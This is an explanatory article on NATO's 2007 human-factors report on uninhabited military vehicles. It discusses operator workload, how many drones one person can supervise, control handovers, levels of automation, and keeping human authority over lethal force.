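# NATO's 2007 Report on the Human Factors of Uninhabited Military Vehicles (RTO-TR-HFM-078)

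## How the report came to be written, 2002–2007

NATO's Research and Technology Organisation published the technical report *Uninhabited Military Vehicles (UMVs): Human Factors Issues in Augmenting the Force* in 2007. It deals with the people who control military aircraft, ground vehicles, boats and submarines that have nobody on board. Human factors is the study of how people work with machines and how to design machines to suit them. A group of specialists from seven countries began writing the report in 2002. They wanted to know the fewest operators who could safely run a given number of vehicles, and which decisions an operator could leave to the machine. Draper, Reising and Taylor (2006) explain in *Two Chapters of Technical Report* that the group preferred "uninhabited" to the usual "unmanned" because women and men serve equally in the armed forces.

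NATO's Research and Technology Organisation (RTO) coordinated defence research among the member states. Its successor, the Science and Technology Organization, works in much the same way, and its *Robots Underpinning Future NATO Operations* (2018) briefly describes the structure. Standing panels of national representatives and scientists each cover a field, such as Human Factors and Medicine (HFM), and set up temporary teams for particular jobs. "HFM-078" is the HFM panel's activity number 78, and "RTG-017" is the number of the research task group that carried it out. The report is numbered RTO-TR-HFM-078, with TR for technical report.

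Countries that join such a group pay for their own part in it. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a later task group's report, Draper and van Breda (2012) list the usual difficulties: no extra money, clashing schedules, international restrictions, and members who also have national research programmes to complete. Such a group is better placed to pool what its members already know than to run a large experiment together.

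An earlier NATO group on "operator-robot interaction" (ORI) met in Bordeaux in October 1992. In the papers of NATO's *Workshop on Critical ORI Issues* (1992), scientists, engineers, soldiers and procurement officers from seven countries reviewed the techniques then available. Ten years later, several air forces were flying drones on operations, and the number of people this required had become a practical problem.

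### How many people an uninhabited aircraft needed

The Predator was an American propeller-driven drone that could watch an area for many hours and also carry missiles. In 2006 Robert Taylor, a British researcher who co-wrote the report's introduction, said that keeping one aircraft on station around the clock took 44 Royal Air Force personnel, only six of them flying crew. For the Global Hawk, a much larger surveillance aircraft, he gave a ground crew of two plus four, or six people for one aircraft. Designers were aiming for one operator to four aircraft.

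Achieving that aim would have cut the Predator's staffing by about 12% if one operator looked after four aircraft at a time, three operators covered the day in shifts, and the work of the 38 people per orbit outside the flying crew did not shrink. Three operators would then serve four orbits, which is 0.75 of a person per orbit instead of six, a cut of almost 90% in the flying crew. The total would fall from 44 to 38.75 people per orbit, so four orbits would need 155 people instead of 176.

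The assumption may be too pessimistic, since better automation might also reduce the 38 posts. But most of the people were in those posts, and halving their number would free 19 people per orbit, compared with 5.25 from the whole improvement in the control station. The calculation also depends on one person being able to do for four aircraft what a crew had been doing for one. Whether that is possible was the task group's main question.

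Accidents were the other worry. In March 2005 the US Air Force completed a study of 221 drone mishaps in the American armed services between 1994 and 2003, ranging from damage of more than $20,000 to the loss of the aircraft. According to Aviation Today's *Learning from UAV Mishaps* (2005), human factors were present in 133 of them, or 60.2%. Moving the crew to the ground had plainly not ended human error. However, the study reclassified existing accident records, and the presence of a human factor did not necessarily mean it was to blame.

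### Five ideas the report relies on

The group hoped to lower the operator/vehicle ratio, which is the number of operators needed for each vehicle. Draper and colleagues give the example of going from three operators for one vehicle to one operator for three vehicles, which cuts the ratio from 3 to 1/3, a ninefold reduction. One operator could not steer three vehicles by hand, and Draper and colleagues say the change would require intelligent help and automation.

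Supervisory control makes this conceivable. A supervisor types in a route, watches the aircraft fly it, and steps in when something changes, such as the target or the weather, whereas a remote pilot constantly corrects the aircraft's path with a stick and throttle. Most vehicles of the time still required an operator who could take manual control. But distance was already a reason to use supervision, since long signal delays make steering by hand difficult or impossible. Draper and colleagues point out that distance causes problems for supervisors too. A low-bandwidth data link gives them only a "keyhole perspective" on the scene, and if the link fails, they can neither notice unexpected events nor react to them.

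Workload is the demand that tasks make on an operator relative to the operator's available mental resources, so the same task can produce different workloads. Following a lorry with the drone's camera while the autopilot holds the course may be comfortable at the start of a shift and a strain at four in the morning. If an engine warning comes on and air traffic control calls at the same moment, the operator may have no mental capacity left for following the lorry.

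Situation awareness has three levels in the report: perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and predicting what comes next. If a drone is running low on fuel, an operator who reads the fuel gauge and the wind speed has the first level. An operator who works out that the fuel will not cover the planned route home against that wind has the second, and one who sees that the aircraft will have to leave in twenty minutes, before its replacement arrives, has the third. The notes on the report that the NATO Science and Technology Organization published in 2018 list what a drone operator has to keep track of: the state of the aircraft and its faults, the data link, position and speed, closed airspace and weather, other traffic and threats, and the purpose of the mission.

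Then there is the level of automation, a step on a scale of how much a machine may decide or do without asking. Some of the scales in use had ten steps and others four or five. The same notes give one with four, for a software assistant that makes plans. Imagine that the assistant finds a thunderstorm on the drone's route:

- At the "manual" level it may not propose a new route on its own.
- With "permission" it may propose one, but must wait until the operator accepts it.
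- With "veto" it proposes a route and flies it unless the operator rejects it within a set time.
- At the "autonomous" level it proposes the route and flies it.

Permission and veto have different effects when the operator is busy with a second aircraft, though they may be nearly the same for an operator with only one. Under permission, the first drone keeps flying towards the storm until somebody looks at its proposed new route, whereas under veto it turns away by itself, even if the new route is bad.

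The five ideas combine into the problem that recurs throughout the report. Having fewer operators per vehicle puts more demand on each operator. Automation can take over some tasks, but an operator who hands them over may lose track of what the vehicle is doing, and will need to know that when the automation fails.

### The mandate and the Leiden workshop

NATO approved the terms of reference before forming the group. Canada, France, Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the United States took part, as did Sweden, which was not then a NATO member. The objective was to use uninhabited vehicles as "force multipliers" that would let the same number of troops do more.

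Draper and colleagues explain why this became a human factors project. They argue that no system is truly uninhabited, because operators will always be in the loop in some way, so how much a vehicle increases a force's effectiveness must depend on how well people can work with it. The terms of reference therefore list human factors problems such as the operator/vehicle ratio, flexible levels of automation, cooperation between crewed and uncrewed vehicles, teams whose members are in different places, and control stations that monitor the operator's state and adapt to it.

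After initial meetings, the group held a workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, in June 2003, attended by more than 40 people. The discussion had five themes: theoretical frameworks, systems of systems (many vehicles and stations that have to work as a single system), cooperative automation and computational intelligence, controls and displays, and human-automation integration.

The participants disagreed about levels of automation. Christopher Miller, an American researcher, wanted operators to delegate by giving the machine a task and its limits, much as an officer does with a subordinate. Erik Hollnagel, who worked in Sweden, wanted to start from what the operator and machine must achieve together and how the operator stays in control. Axel Schulte, from Germany, wanted a machine partner that understands the mission's goal and does part of the supervising.

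The task group never quite settled the matter, and its report includes all three approaches. The final chapter recommends delegation outright and calls Hollnagel's model of control a good basis for understanding what automation does. Schulte's idea is central to a chapter of about 80 pages, but the report's conclusions do not mention it by name.

### What the group produced

The group planned to end its work with a symposium in Biarritz, France, in 2006. In September of that year, the US Air Force Research Laboratory released the report's first and last chapters as an interim paper, with "Unmanned" in the title instead of "Uninhabited". NATO published the full report in 2007.

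The report has eight chapters. The first is an introduction, and the second, which the group added after later meetings, covers scenarios and the vehicles' military uses. Chapters 3 to 7 take the five Leiden themes in order: theory, systems of systems, machines that think and cooperate with the operator (called "cooperative automation" at Leiden), the operator's controls and displays, and how to fit people and automation together. Chapter 5 alone ends at about page 290. Chapter 8 summarizes the report and gives its conclusions.

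The last chapter cuts the material up differently. It has five issues of its own, with 35 conclusions among them.

| Issue in chapter 8 | Conclusions |
|---|---|
| Human authority and responsibility, above all over lethal force | 4 |
| The operator's role alongside advanced automation | 8 |
| Handover of control between operators, crews and stations | 8 |
| Design of control stations and their interfaces | 7 |
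| Operators' skills, teams and training | 8 |

Handover takes up a surprising amount of the report, about 24 pages of the fourth chapter, and gets as many conclusions as the whole question of what operators should do alongside an advanced machine. The report describes it as one of the most complex and risky phases of operating uninhabited vehicles.

The terms of reference had called for "optimization" of the operator/vehicle ratio, but none of the 35 conclusions gives the number of vehicles one person can control. The closest is that a new kind of interface "may be required" before a single supervisor can control several semi-autonomous vehicles. Force multiplication is mentioned by name only once, in the last conclusion, where the gain comes from recruitment, because the armed forces can choose operators from a larger pool of people if operating a vehicle takes only general skills.

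This may simply have been prudent. Draper and colleagues admit that no integrated theory of how to combine people and automation had yet appeared, and they call the problem "wicked", with no simple solutions. They also quote an engineer's lesson that no single method of autonomy is best for every task. If that is right, a single figure for vehicles per operator would not have meant much, since it would depend on the vehicle, the task and the conditions at the time.

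The report is mainly a survey of existing research, some of it by the members themselves, with recommendations drawn from it. Draper and van Breda, whose own task group built on the report, call it a "comprehensive review". A conclusion in the last chapter may rest on several experiments or only on the judgement of experienced people, and the wording seldom shows which. The middle chapters describe the experiments. Hana Nováková, Michal Reinštein and Vladimír Kubelka went through them for the NATO Science and Technology Organization and published notes with page references in 2018. This account is based on those notes, the 2006 text of chapters 1 and 8, and papers by people who took part.

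## What the report found about workload, trust and crews

In the report's last chapter, Draper and colleagues write that automation "does not reduce operator workload per se." It may change the kind of work, or even add to it. An operator who used to steer the vehicle now has to watch both the vehicle and the automation that steers it, and they think this may well take more mental effort than steering by hand. If so, a force that buys better automation can't assume that each operator will have time for a second vehicle.

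People are bad at watching an autopilot for long periods. Tvaryanas (2006) reviewed the research for the US Air Force in *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control*. People who watch for rare signals begin to miss more of them, or respond more slowly, after about 20 to 35 minutes. In one experiment, the decline began within two or three minutes and levelled off at 70–80% of the initial response rate. Predator operators' reaction times rose by 7.1–17.8% over an eight-hour shift, and 92% of the operators reported "moderate" to "total" boredom.

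The same operators also had more frequent lapses of attention, which are probably more dangerous than the slower reactions because an operator can miss a warning altogether during a lapse. Someone who took two seconds to respond at the start of the shift would take at most about 2.4 at the end, and the difference seldom matters to an aircraft circling at altitude.

Draper and colleagues say the long-term problem with automation is that operators who hardly ever fly by hand get worse at it, though they give no figures for how fast this happens. When something goes wrong, the operator has to work out what the automation was doing, diagnose the fault and perhaps take over manually, all at once. They write that for people who rely almost fully on automation, any abnormal situation "will inevitably cause human overload". "Inevitably" is too strong, since a good warning or a second person could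 spread the load.

The sudden spike still matters a great deal for staffing. Suppose an operator is busy 20% of the time for nearly all of an eight-hour shift, but for ten minutes has 50% more work than one person can do. The average for the shift is about 23%, so the operator seems able to handle three more aircraft. But the operator already needs a second person's help during those ten minutes.

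### How many vehicles one person can run

The most direct experiment on how many vehicles one operator can handle used simulated missiles. Mary Cummings, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a simulation of the Tactical Tomahawk, a US Navy cruise missile that an operator can redirect in flight. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes its two screens. One had a map of the missiles and targets. The other had a chat window and a table of which missile could still reach which target. The 42 Navy participants had 8, 12 or 16 missiles to look after. They coped with 8 and 12, but with 16 they did worse on three measures of performance and lost situation awareness.

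Tvaryanas compares this with air traffic control, where controllers' situation awareness fell sharply above 8 to 10 aircraft in one study and was worse with 17 than with 11 in two others. He concludes that more than about 12 vehicles may saturate an operator who only has to set new goals for them.

That condition excludes most of the drones then in service. A missile makes one trip and sends back no video, while sending back video is a surveillance drone's purpose. Operators did markedly worse with even a single drone when its camera made heavy demands on them. The US Air Force had also tested a Predator station in which one pilot and four camera operators ran four aircraft, and feedback from the tests suggested that fast-changing missions might need two pilots. That is five or six people for four aircraft, or 1.25 to 1.5 per aircraft, compared with at least two in the usual crew. Designers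 had wanted one operator for four aircraft.

Robotics researchers had a more general way of working out the number, which they called fan-out. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can carry on acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the operator then needs to give it new instructions:

Fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Say a drone can search by itself for five minutes and then needs one minute of the operator's time. While it searches, the operator can give a minute each to five other drones, so the fan-out is 5 ÷ 1 + 1 = 6.

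Six drones is the upper limit because it would keep the operator busy every minute. In the missile experiment, performance fell once people were busy about 70% of the time, which in this example means four drones. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) argue that a prediction must also include the time vehicles lose waiting for their operator, since a long enough wait could make the system fail. If each visit takes an extra minute because the operator must first notice the request and work out what the drone has been doing, the calculation becomes 5 ÷ 2 + 1 = 3.5, so the operator can handle only three drones.

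The task group did not use fan-out in its conclusions, and Cummings and Mitchell published too late to influence it. The report instead quotes the missile result of 8 to 12. The fan-out formula would have helped readers see why that range does not apply to other vehicles. A drone whose camera needs constant attention has a neglect time close to zero, so its fan-out is about one, even if it flies itself well.

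### Chat messages and sound

The missile experiment also had an unplanned result. Participants received questions through the chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. The experimenters told them repeatedly that redirecting missiles came first and chat last, but many answered all the chat messages first, even when a missile urgently needed a new target.

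Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering a message ten seconds after such an alert. Chattiness went with worse overall performance, with a correlation of −0.292, so it could account for under 9% of the differences in performance (the square of the correlation). Cummings calls the analysis exploratory, and the reported statistics may overstate the strength of the evidence a little. The p-value of 0.008 (the chance of a correlation this strong if there were no real link) fits about 80 observations rather than 42, so she probably counted each person's sessions separately. With 42 independent observations, the p-value would have been about 0.06. The experiment firmly establishes that people ignored a clear order of priorities, but it is less certain how much this hurt their performance.

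Cummings suggested software that would hold back messages until the operator was less busy, but warned that such adaptive systems are hard to design. The task group was also interested in presenting some information through sound instead of visually. It considered speech, earcons (short tones with an agreed meaning), auditory icons (sounds that resemble the thing they stand for) and spatial audio (sounds that seem to come from a particular direction), together called SEAS. Jones (2005) tested these cues in two studies of drone control for a master's thesis, *The Integration Of Audio Into Multimodal Interfaces*. The cues made people more accurate and quicker to react, particularly on a secondary monitoring task, and seemed to help most when workload was high. According to the report, operators also felt less loaded with SEAS than with a purely visual display.

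Alongside its account of SEAS, the report says that people processed nearly three times as much information when it reached them through several senses instead of one. Jones's summary of the results gives no such multiple. The figure may come from laboratory work on memory. In *Multimodal Working Memory*, for example, Samman, Sims and Stanney (2005) found that items remembered from different senses did not interfere with each other, which they took to mean that each sense has its own pool of working memory. Even if people can hold three times as much in mind, they still have to make decisions about it one at a time, so the figure is no reason to expect one operator to run three times as many drones.

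### Trust and delay

In the report's account of trust, operators weigh their confidence in the system against their confidence in themselves, and the ratio indicates how much risk they will accept. Whether they switch to an automatic mode depends on how that mode has behaved before, how likely it is to fail and how good they are at manual control.

This explains why operators might stick with automation they know to be faulty. Taking over means extra work, and operators who are already busy may judge that manual control would be riskier. Fading skills would make the problem worse, because operators who doubt their own flying will leave the automation on and get even less practice.

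Delay undermines the operator's confidence in both the vehicle and their own commands. When information from a distant vehicle arrives late, the operator's picture of it is out of date, and the report links such delays to more errors and a gradual loss of understanding. If a drone has not turned two seconds after the command, the operator cannot tell whether the link is slow, the drone is faulty or the command was wrong. Tvaryanas puts the longest delay at which an operator can steer by hand at about one second, and satellite links cause delays of that length or longer.

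Many operators adapt to delayed feedback with a "move and wait" strategy, making a small movement and waiting to see its result before making the next. For example, a bomb-disposal robot travelling at one metre per second would cross 20 metres in 20 seconds without stopping. With a delay of 1.5 seconds, an operator who checks every two metres waits ten times, so the trip takes 35 seconds. The robot moves jerkily, and the strategy limits unwanted movements but doesn't prevent them all. Operators could in principle anticipate the delayed result and keep going, but the report says they rarely do. This anticipation appears only after a great many trials, in tasks people have already mastered, and even then they predict little more than whether the action will succeed.

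Unlike a ground robot, an aeroplane can't stand still while its operator waits, so the practical choices are to let automation steer it or to give control to somebody closer.

### Handover of control

Some handovers change the operator. In a time transfer, a fresh operator takes over the same job from a tired one, because the aircraft can stay up longer than a person can stay alert. In a function transfer, the next operator has a different task. In a skill transfer, the next stage of the flight needs someone with different training, such as a landing specialist. In a vehicle transfer, the new operator takes over the whole aircraft: command, navigation, radio, safety, cameras or weapons, and the data link.

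How much of a vehicle a station can take over depends on its level of interoperability. The report lists five:

1. The station receives the vehicle's images or data second-hand.
2. It receives them directly from the vehicle.
3. It controls the payload, such as a camera.
4. It also controls the vehicle, except for take-off and landing.
5. It controls everything, including take-off and landing.

Higher levels need more expensive equipment and more specialized training, but they can remove the need for intermediaries. For example, soldiers with a level 3 station could point a drone's camera themselves instead of asking its crew.

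Handovers have caused accidents. Tvaryanas describes mishaps in which the receiving station had the wrong settings, and others in which the new operator did not know the state of the system. Both he and the report use a finding from a laboratory study of air traffic control that Kidd and Kinkade published in 1959. Controllers performed markedly worse in their first five minutes after taking over, but the drop was about half as large if they first worked in parallel with the outgoing controller, or watched and listened in.

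Later accident records support this less strongly than they appear to. In one study of air traffic controllers' errors, nearly half came in the first 30 minutes on position. If controllers often worked for about an hour at a stretch, about half of the errors would fall in that period even if handovers had no effect. Tvaryanas found no study specifically on drone handovers.

Breaks are the usual remedy for boredom, but every break requires a handover. If operators perform poorly for the first five minutes after taking over, eight-hour shifts on a 24-hour flight would produce 15 minutes of poor performance. Replacing operators every half hour, before their attention has slipped very far, would mean 48 takeovers and four hours of poor performance. With four-hour shifts, the total would be half an hour, and a short overlap between operators could halve that. Four hours is also the longest period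 of continuous monitoring that one researcher cited by Tvaryanas would allow. Army drone operators preferred longer turns because they felt they understood the situation better, but their ability to spot targets at night suffered on flights of eight to ten hours, though not on flights of three.

Draper and colleagues say that when control is transferred, the incoming operator must have at least the same situation awareness as the outgoing one. That standard could be too low if the outgoing operator has been watching a screen for eight hours, and they add that incoming operators should aim to predict what will happen next. They also want crews to plan each handover before the mission and use a tested checklist. The report recommends a folder with the flight plan, the handover point, the data-link settings and the emergency plans, and a display that shows both operators at once who has control.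 These are sensible recommendations, but there is no instrument for measuring situation awareness, so in practice a crew can only check that the briefing took place.

### Crews, training and control stations

Because a drone's crew doesn't have to fit inside the aircraft, it can include specialists who are hundreds of miles away. One idea in the report is to train a special team for emergencies instead of training every operator for them. This team could rehearse rare faults and work from a station with better diagnostic displays. Tvaryanas makes the same proposal and says the American space programme had used this method successfully.

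The weakness is that the team has to take over in the middle of an emergency. If its members need five minutes to understand the situation, they can help with a slow fuel leak but not with an engine failure shortly after take-off. Ordinary operators would still have to learn to handle faults that need an immediate response.

Spreading the crew out can also cause problems, though the evidence is mixed. In one simulated drone task, communication was less stable between people in different places than between people in the same room. In another, distance did not detectably harm teamwork or situation awareness. But that experiment used fixed three-person crews, who needed about four 40-minute missions to reach their best performance. Two crews who meet only to hand over an aircraft may have just a few minutes together. The report recommends that teams meet face to face early on and receive training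 in how to handle disagreements.

Draper and colleagues recommend preventing the loss of skills through regular dedicated training, or by making operators do critical tasks by hand at certain times even though the automation could do them. They also advise against monitoring and manual control at the same time. These recommendations conflict when one person has four drones, because flying one by hand means monitoring the other three. A colleague would have to take over those three, or the practice would have to happen in training. Operators could practise on the real control station with simulated targets on the display. Dutch engineers who had built such a system for fighter aircraft marked every simulated symbol with a small "v" so that pilots would not mistake it for a real one.

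In one of their training conclusions, Draper and colleagues write that experience lets operators handle immediate tasks automatically and save their attention for future problems. Tvaryanas's review contains an almost identical sentence, which he bases on a study of Army drone operators. He adds that the benefit is specific to the tasks people have practised and does not carry over widely. Draper and colleagues leave that out, although it counts against their hope that highly automated vehicles will need only general skills.

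It also makes the lack of a standard control station more serious. Crewed aircraft have long displayed airspeed, altitude and heading in the same "T" arrangement, so pilots can change aircraft without unlearning much. Each drone manufacturer designed its own station, so operators who moved to another drone got little or no benefit from what they already knew. Draper and colleagues want common standards to reduce errors and training costs, but elsewhere they say interfaces should not be "one-size-fits-all". The two views are compatible if the basic flight information always sits in the same place and the rest varies with the vehicle and mission.

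The case for immersive displays, which surround operators with the vehicle's environment so that they feel present in it, is more speculative. Immersion might keep supervisors engaged when they could otherwise "fall out" of the control loop and have trouble getting back in. Robert Stone, a British specialist in virtual reality, had told the Leiden workshop that its use was mostly unjustified.

For an operator with several vehicles, the evidence in the report favours Stone's view. The conclusion cites no experiment in which immersion prevented the decline in attention, and chapter 4 notes that people did worse at some tasks with three-dimensional displays than with flat ones. Operators can also become too engaged. The missile operators became too absorbed in chat, and Tvaryanas describes drone operators so intent on finding targets that they neglected the aircraft. Feeling present in one drone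 could make it easier to forget the others. Immersion makes more sense for somebody steering a single robot through a building. For supervisors of several vehicles, the sound cues that Jones tested had better support, and they leave the operator's eyes free.

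## How the report proposed to divide authority between people and machines

Software that takes over an operator's tasks also takes over some of the operator's decisions. Draper and colleagues were willing to let software make many of these decisions, but they wanted a person to make the final decision to engage a target.

The report proposed that people keep authority over attacks, mainly because machines could not reliably tell fighters from civilians. International law requires fighters to make themselves recognizable, but well-organized fighters in modern wars ignore this. They mix with the population, avoid military-looking vehicles and use sophisticated deceptions, so software that searches for tanks will miss them. An experienced person can consider the wider context, judge what an attack would lead to, and sometimes see through a new trick.

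This argument shows only that the machines of 2006 were bad at recognizing targets. Remote operators watching through a narrow, low-bandwidth "keyhole" may not be able to tell a spade from a rifle either. Draper and colleagues also argue that computers cannot understand what information means, so they cannot appreciate the effects of lethal force. This objection applies even to a machine that identifies every fighter correctly, because it still could not judge whether it was right to attack one of them at a wedding.

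People may delegate some responsibility to a machine, but they remain accountable for having delegated it. It is less clear which people are accountable. According to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's notes on the report, uninhabited vehicles might shift responsibility from users' decisions during a mission to engineers' decisions during design. If a drone's software mistakes a bus for a military lorry because a programmer set a threshold too low three years earlier, it seems unfair to blame only the operator who had ten seconds to check. Every weapon must pass a legal review before it enters service, but the review can't determine who is to blame for a particular strike.

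Draper and colleagues quote Air Chief Marshal Sir Brian Burridge, who had commanded the British forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He predicted that international law would not accept battles fought with armed drones "controlled from 10 time zones away". He also thought that winning over local people required an "emotional connectivity with the battlespace", and that robotic warfare would weaken it.

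The argument for a human decision doesn't support this prediction, because a crew ten time zones away can still make that decision. American crews in Nevada were already flying armed Predators over Iraq. Burridge may have been right that distance makes judgement worse, but the passage contains no legal rule that distance would break.

### When the radio link fails

Operators need a radio link to control vehicles remotely, but sunspots or enemy jamming can disrupt it. Draper and colleagues therefore want vehicles that can still complete their missions within the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may use its weapons). They give the example of a rule that a vehicle may use force only if its operator authorizes it.

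A surveillance drone that loses its link can meet both demands by continuing to take pictures, but an armed drone cannot if the operator has not yet authorized a strike. An enemy with a good jammer can therefore stop the attack, and a force that insists on human control has to accept this.

Poor communication is normal underwater because radio waves hardly travel through seawater. The NATO Science and Technology Organization's notes list three options for an uninhabited submarine that meets a minefield. It could report the mines and wait for instructions, which works only with a communication link. It could also decide for itself that its path is blocked and look for another, or dispose of the mines along its path.

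The effect of a cut link on an aircraft depends on how much authority its software has. For example, a drone flying at 40 metres per second might detect a missile battery ahead when it is 12 kilometres, or five minutes, from the edge of the missiles' range. Its software can plan a detour, but the operator is busy with another aircraft for six minutes. The table shows what would happen under each of the report's four authority settings, assuming that "veto" gives the operator one minute to refuse.

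| Setting | Operator busy for six minutes | Link cut |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The software proposes nothing. The drone is 2.4 km inside missile range before the operator starts planning a detour. | The drone flies into range. |
| Permission | The proposed detour waits on the screen. The drone is 2.4 km inside range before the operator accepts it. | The drone flies into range. |
| Veto | The drone turns after one minute, 9.6 km short of the range. | The drone turns after one minute. |
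| Autonomous | The drone turns at once. | The drone turns at once. |

When the link fails, the four settings work as only two. "Permission" works like "manual" because the operator cannot give permission. "Veto" works like "autonomous" with a minute's delay, since the software proceeds if it receives no refusal, even though the operator may never have seen the proposal.

That is probably what everyone would want for a detour, but it would be terrible for a weapon, since under "veto" a drone could attack just because its radio had failed. "Permission" would hold the weapon back, but under that setting the drone would also fly into missile range instead of taking the detour. So one vehicle needs different settings for different tasks, and somebody has to choose them before the link fails.

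### Four faults of conventional automation

The report's fifth chapter attributes the problems with conventional automation to complexity, brittleness, opacity and literalism. The missile battery can illustrate all four. The drone's software is too complex if the operator can't remember which of its modes would make the drone turn. It is brittle if its designers assumed that batteries stay where the map shows them, and this one has moved. It is opaque if the drone turns and the display doesn't show why. It is literal if the operator orders it to reach the target by noon and it flies the drone straight through the missiles' range to be on time.

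A better display would help with opacity but do little about brittleness. According to Draper and colleagues, programmers typically fix the rules of decision software early in the design, so the software cannot handle situations they did not foresee. Draper and colleagues link only one of their four remedies, the artificial cognitive unit, to these faults, but the other three would also help with some of them.

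### Contracts and plays

Robert Taylor proposed a set of contracts between the operator and the machine, called Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT). For each task, the operator agrees how much the software may do by itself. The operator keeps overall control and can take the task back.

PACT has six levels: under command, at call, advisory, in support, direct support and automatic. An operator could set detours to "direct support", so that the drone avoids the missiles unless told not to, but keep weapons "under command". The report also uses the levels to measure progress. For an uninhabited submarine, the aim was to raise the PACT level at which it could handle uncertain surroundings.

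The contracts mainly help with complexity, because an operator who has agreed to them knows what the drone is allowed to do without remembering every mode. They don't solve brittleness, because a contract probably won't cover something nobody anticipated, such as a mobile missile battery.

Christopher Miller wanted operators to delegate goals to software. His draft chapter for a NATO technical report, *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005), describes an interface called Playbook, in which the operator calls a "play" much as a sports team does. In the play "Overfly target", an aircraft takes off, flies to the target and takes pictures. The operator can leave all of this to the software, order only "Fly to target", or give the waypoints one by one.

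The level of the task, the machine's authority and the resources it controls together determine how much automation a system has. Miller compares this with business travel. An assistant told to get the boss to Los Angeles on Monday has more freedom than one told which website to use. The assistant has still more freedom if they can book without approval or have a bigger budget.

The software's authority can vary within a single play. In one of Miller's examples, the software needs approval for its plan to get an aircraft airborne, may decide how to fly to the target, and may only recommend how to photograph it. Authority can also vary by resource. The software might use a company's own drone freely but need permission to use the battalion's. If the rules of engagement require a person to approve every weapons release, the software can never have more than "approval" authority for a task that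 includes one.

The three scales overlap a good deal, as the missile battery shows:

| What the software may do about the battery | Four settings | PACT | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Manual | Under command | None |
| Suggest a detour if the operator asks | Manual | At call | (no exact match) |
| Criticize the operator's own route | (no exact match) | (no exact match) | Monitor |
| Suggest a detour and leave the decision to the operator | (no exact match) | Advisory | Recommend |
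| Fly the detour once the operator accepts it | Permission | In support | Approval |
| Fly the detour unless the operator stops it | Veto | Direct support | Override |
| Fly the detour without waiting | Autonomous | Automatic | Inform or full |

Playbook's best contribution is to keep software from following orders too literally. Software given only a list of waypoints will fly to them even if that takes the vehicle within missile range. If it is told instead to photograph a target while staying out of missile range, it can choose another route without a new order, but the operator has to remember to include the missiles in the instructions.

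Miller acknowledges that existing versions of Playbook had mostly kept the machine's authority constant, so the seven levels were still a proposal. Miller also acknowledges that Playbook couldn't guarantee that a supervisor with the right to override would do so in time, or that the override wouldn't make the system unstable. This is a serious gap if the supervisor is busy with another aircraft.

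Draper and colleagues recommend delegation because it has worked throughout the history of warfare and people already know and trust it. But the comparison with human subordinates overstates what the machine can do. A lieutenant sent to photograph a bridge knows why somebody wants the picture and will report if the bridge is gone, whereas a machine that follows the order literally may return only a picture of the river.

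### Hollnagel's layers of control

Erik Hollnagel's Extended Control Model (ECOM) is a way of analysing the operator and machine together, and doesn't itself give the machine any authority. It divides control into four layers that are active at the same time. For the drone, tracking means making small corrections to hold its heading. Regulating means choosing headings and speeds, for example to keep clear of other aircraft. Monitoring means comparing the flight with the plan, which is how somebody would notice that the battery lies on the route. Targeting means setting the goals, including deciding whether the pictures are still worth the risk.

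Draper and colleagues offer Hollnagel's approach of starting from the joint task as an alternative to the common practice of automating from the bottom up, component by component. If a designer gives tracking and regulating to an autopilot, for example, the supervisor still has to decide whether to continue, but learns about ice on the wings only if the display shows it. A pilot flying by hand might have noticed that the ice was making the aircraft respond sluggishly.

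ECOM is therefore most useful for reducing opacity, because designers can use it to work out what the operator needs to know about the past, present and future. It doesn't determine who should choose the detour. A designer could combine it with PACT or Playbook, which may be why the task group saw no need to pick one.

### A machine that shares the supervising

Reiner Onken and Axel Schulte, two German engineers, proposed a more capable machine, an artificial cognitive unit. Their chapter borrows a distinction between three kinds of human performance: people carry out practised skills almost without thinking, follow rules in familiar situations, and reason from what they know when no rule fits. Conventional aircraft automation mostly works at the level of skills. The proposed unit would also follow rules and reason, so it could do part of the supervising.

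According to the NATO Science and Technology Organization's notes, if the drone had an ACU, it would receive a radar warning and interpret it as a sign of a missile battery ahead. It would then check which of its goals matter now, such as surviving and photographing the bridge. Next it would plan how to change the situation to reach those goals, turn the plan into a schedule of instructions, and pass them to the autopilot.

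The operator would work with the ACU as a partner. Their abilities partly overlap, so tasks could move between them as the situation changed. The ACU would also monitor the operator, and might detect that the operator had overlooked the radar warning. Draper and colleagues give it responsibility at the supervisory level, but "not necessarily authority", so somebody would still have to decide whether it could fly the detour without permission.

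An ACU should be less brittle than an autopilot because it can look for a new plan when the old one fails. It could discuss the plan with the operator in anything from raw data to human-like language, which is meant to reduce opacity and literalism. Draper and colleagues also hope it will offset some of the harm caused by complexity.

This is the most ambitious of the four remedies and the hardest to accept fully. The ACU relies on knowledge its developers supply beforehand and information it gathers during the mission. It may combine known facts in new ways, but it won't pursue a goal its developers forgot to include. Another chapter of the report states that artificial intelligence will never handle anything it isn't designed to handle.

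Predictability is another difficulty. The ACU's designers wanted automation to be predictable, but Draper and colleagues see an "inexorable trade off" between higher levels of automation and unpredictability. Automation that can find a detour nobody else thought of will sometimes surprise the operator. Assistants for crewed cockpits, such as the Cockpit Assistant System and the Crew Assistant Military Aircraft, offered some precedents, but a pilot on board can check on the assistant by looking out of the window, which a distant operator can't do.

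### Swarms and supervisors

The swarm gives machines more authority than any other design in the report. Draper and colleagues describe a scale of ten levels of autonomous control for an aircraft's onboard computer. In the version the US military used, level 1 is remote guidance, and an aircraft at level 4 can replan its own route, as it would to detour around the battery. Levels 5 and above cover how well a group of aircraft works together, and level 10 is a fully autonomous swarm.

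The scale conflates how many aircraft the automation controls with how much it may do without permission, two questions that Miller keeps separate. Four drones could coordinate closely and still need the operator's permission for every turn. A high level on this scale therefore doesn't show how much authority the operator has kept.

Ants coordinate by leaving trails of chemicals, called pheromones, for other ants to follow. Drones could use digital pheromones, which Draper and colleagues describe as based on the strength of electrical fields. A drone that found something interesting could strengthen the signal there, and others would move towards it without anyone giving them a route. In a computer simulation, a swarm with digital pheromones significantly outperformed drones that did not act as a swarm.

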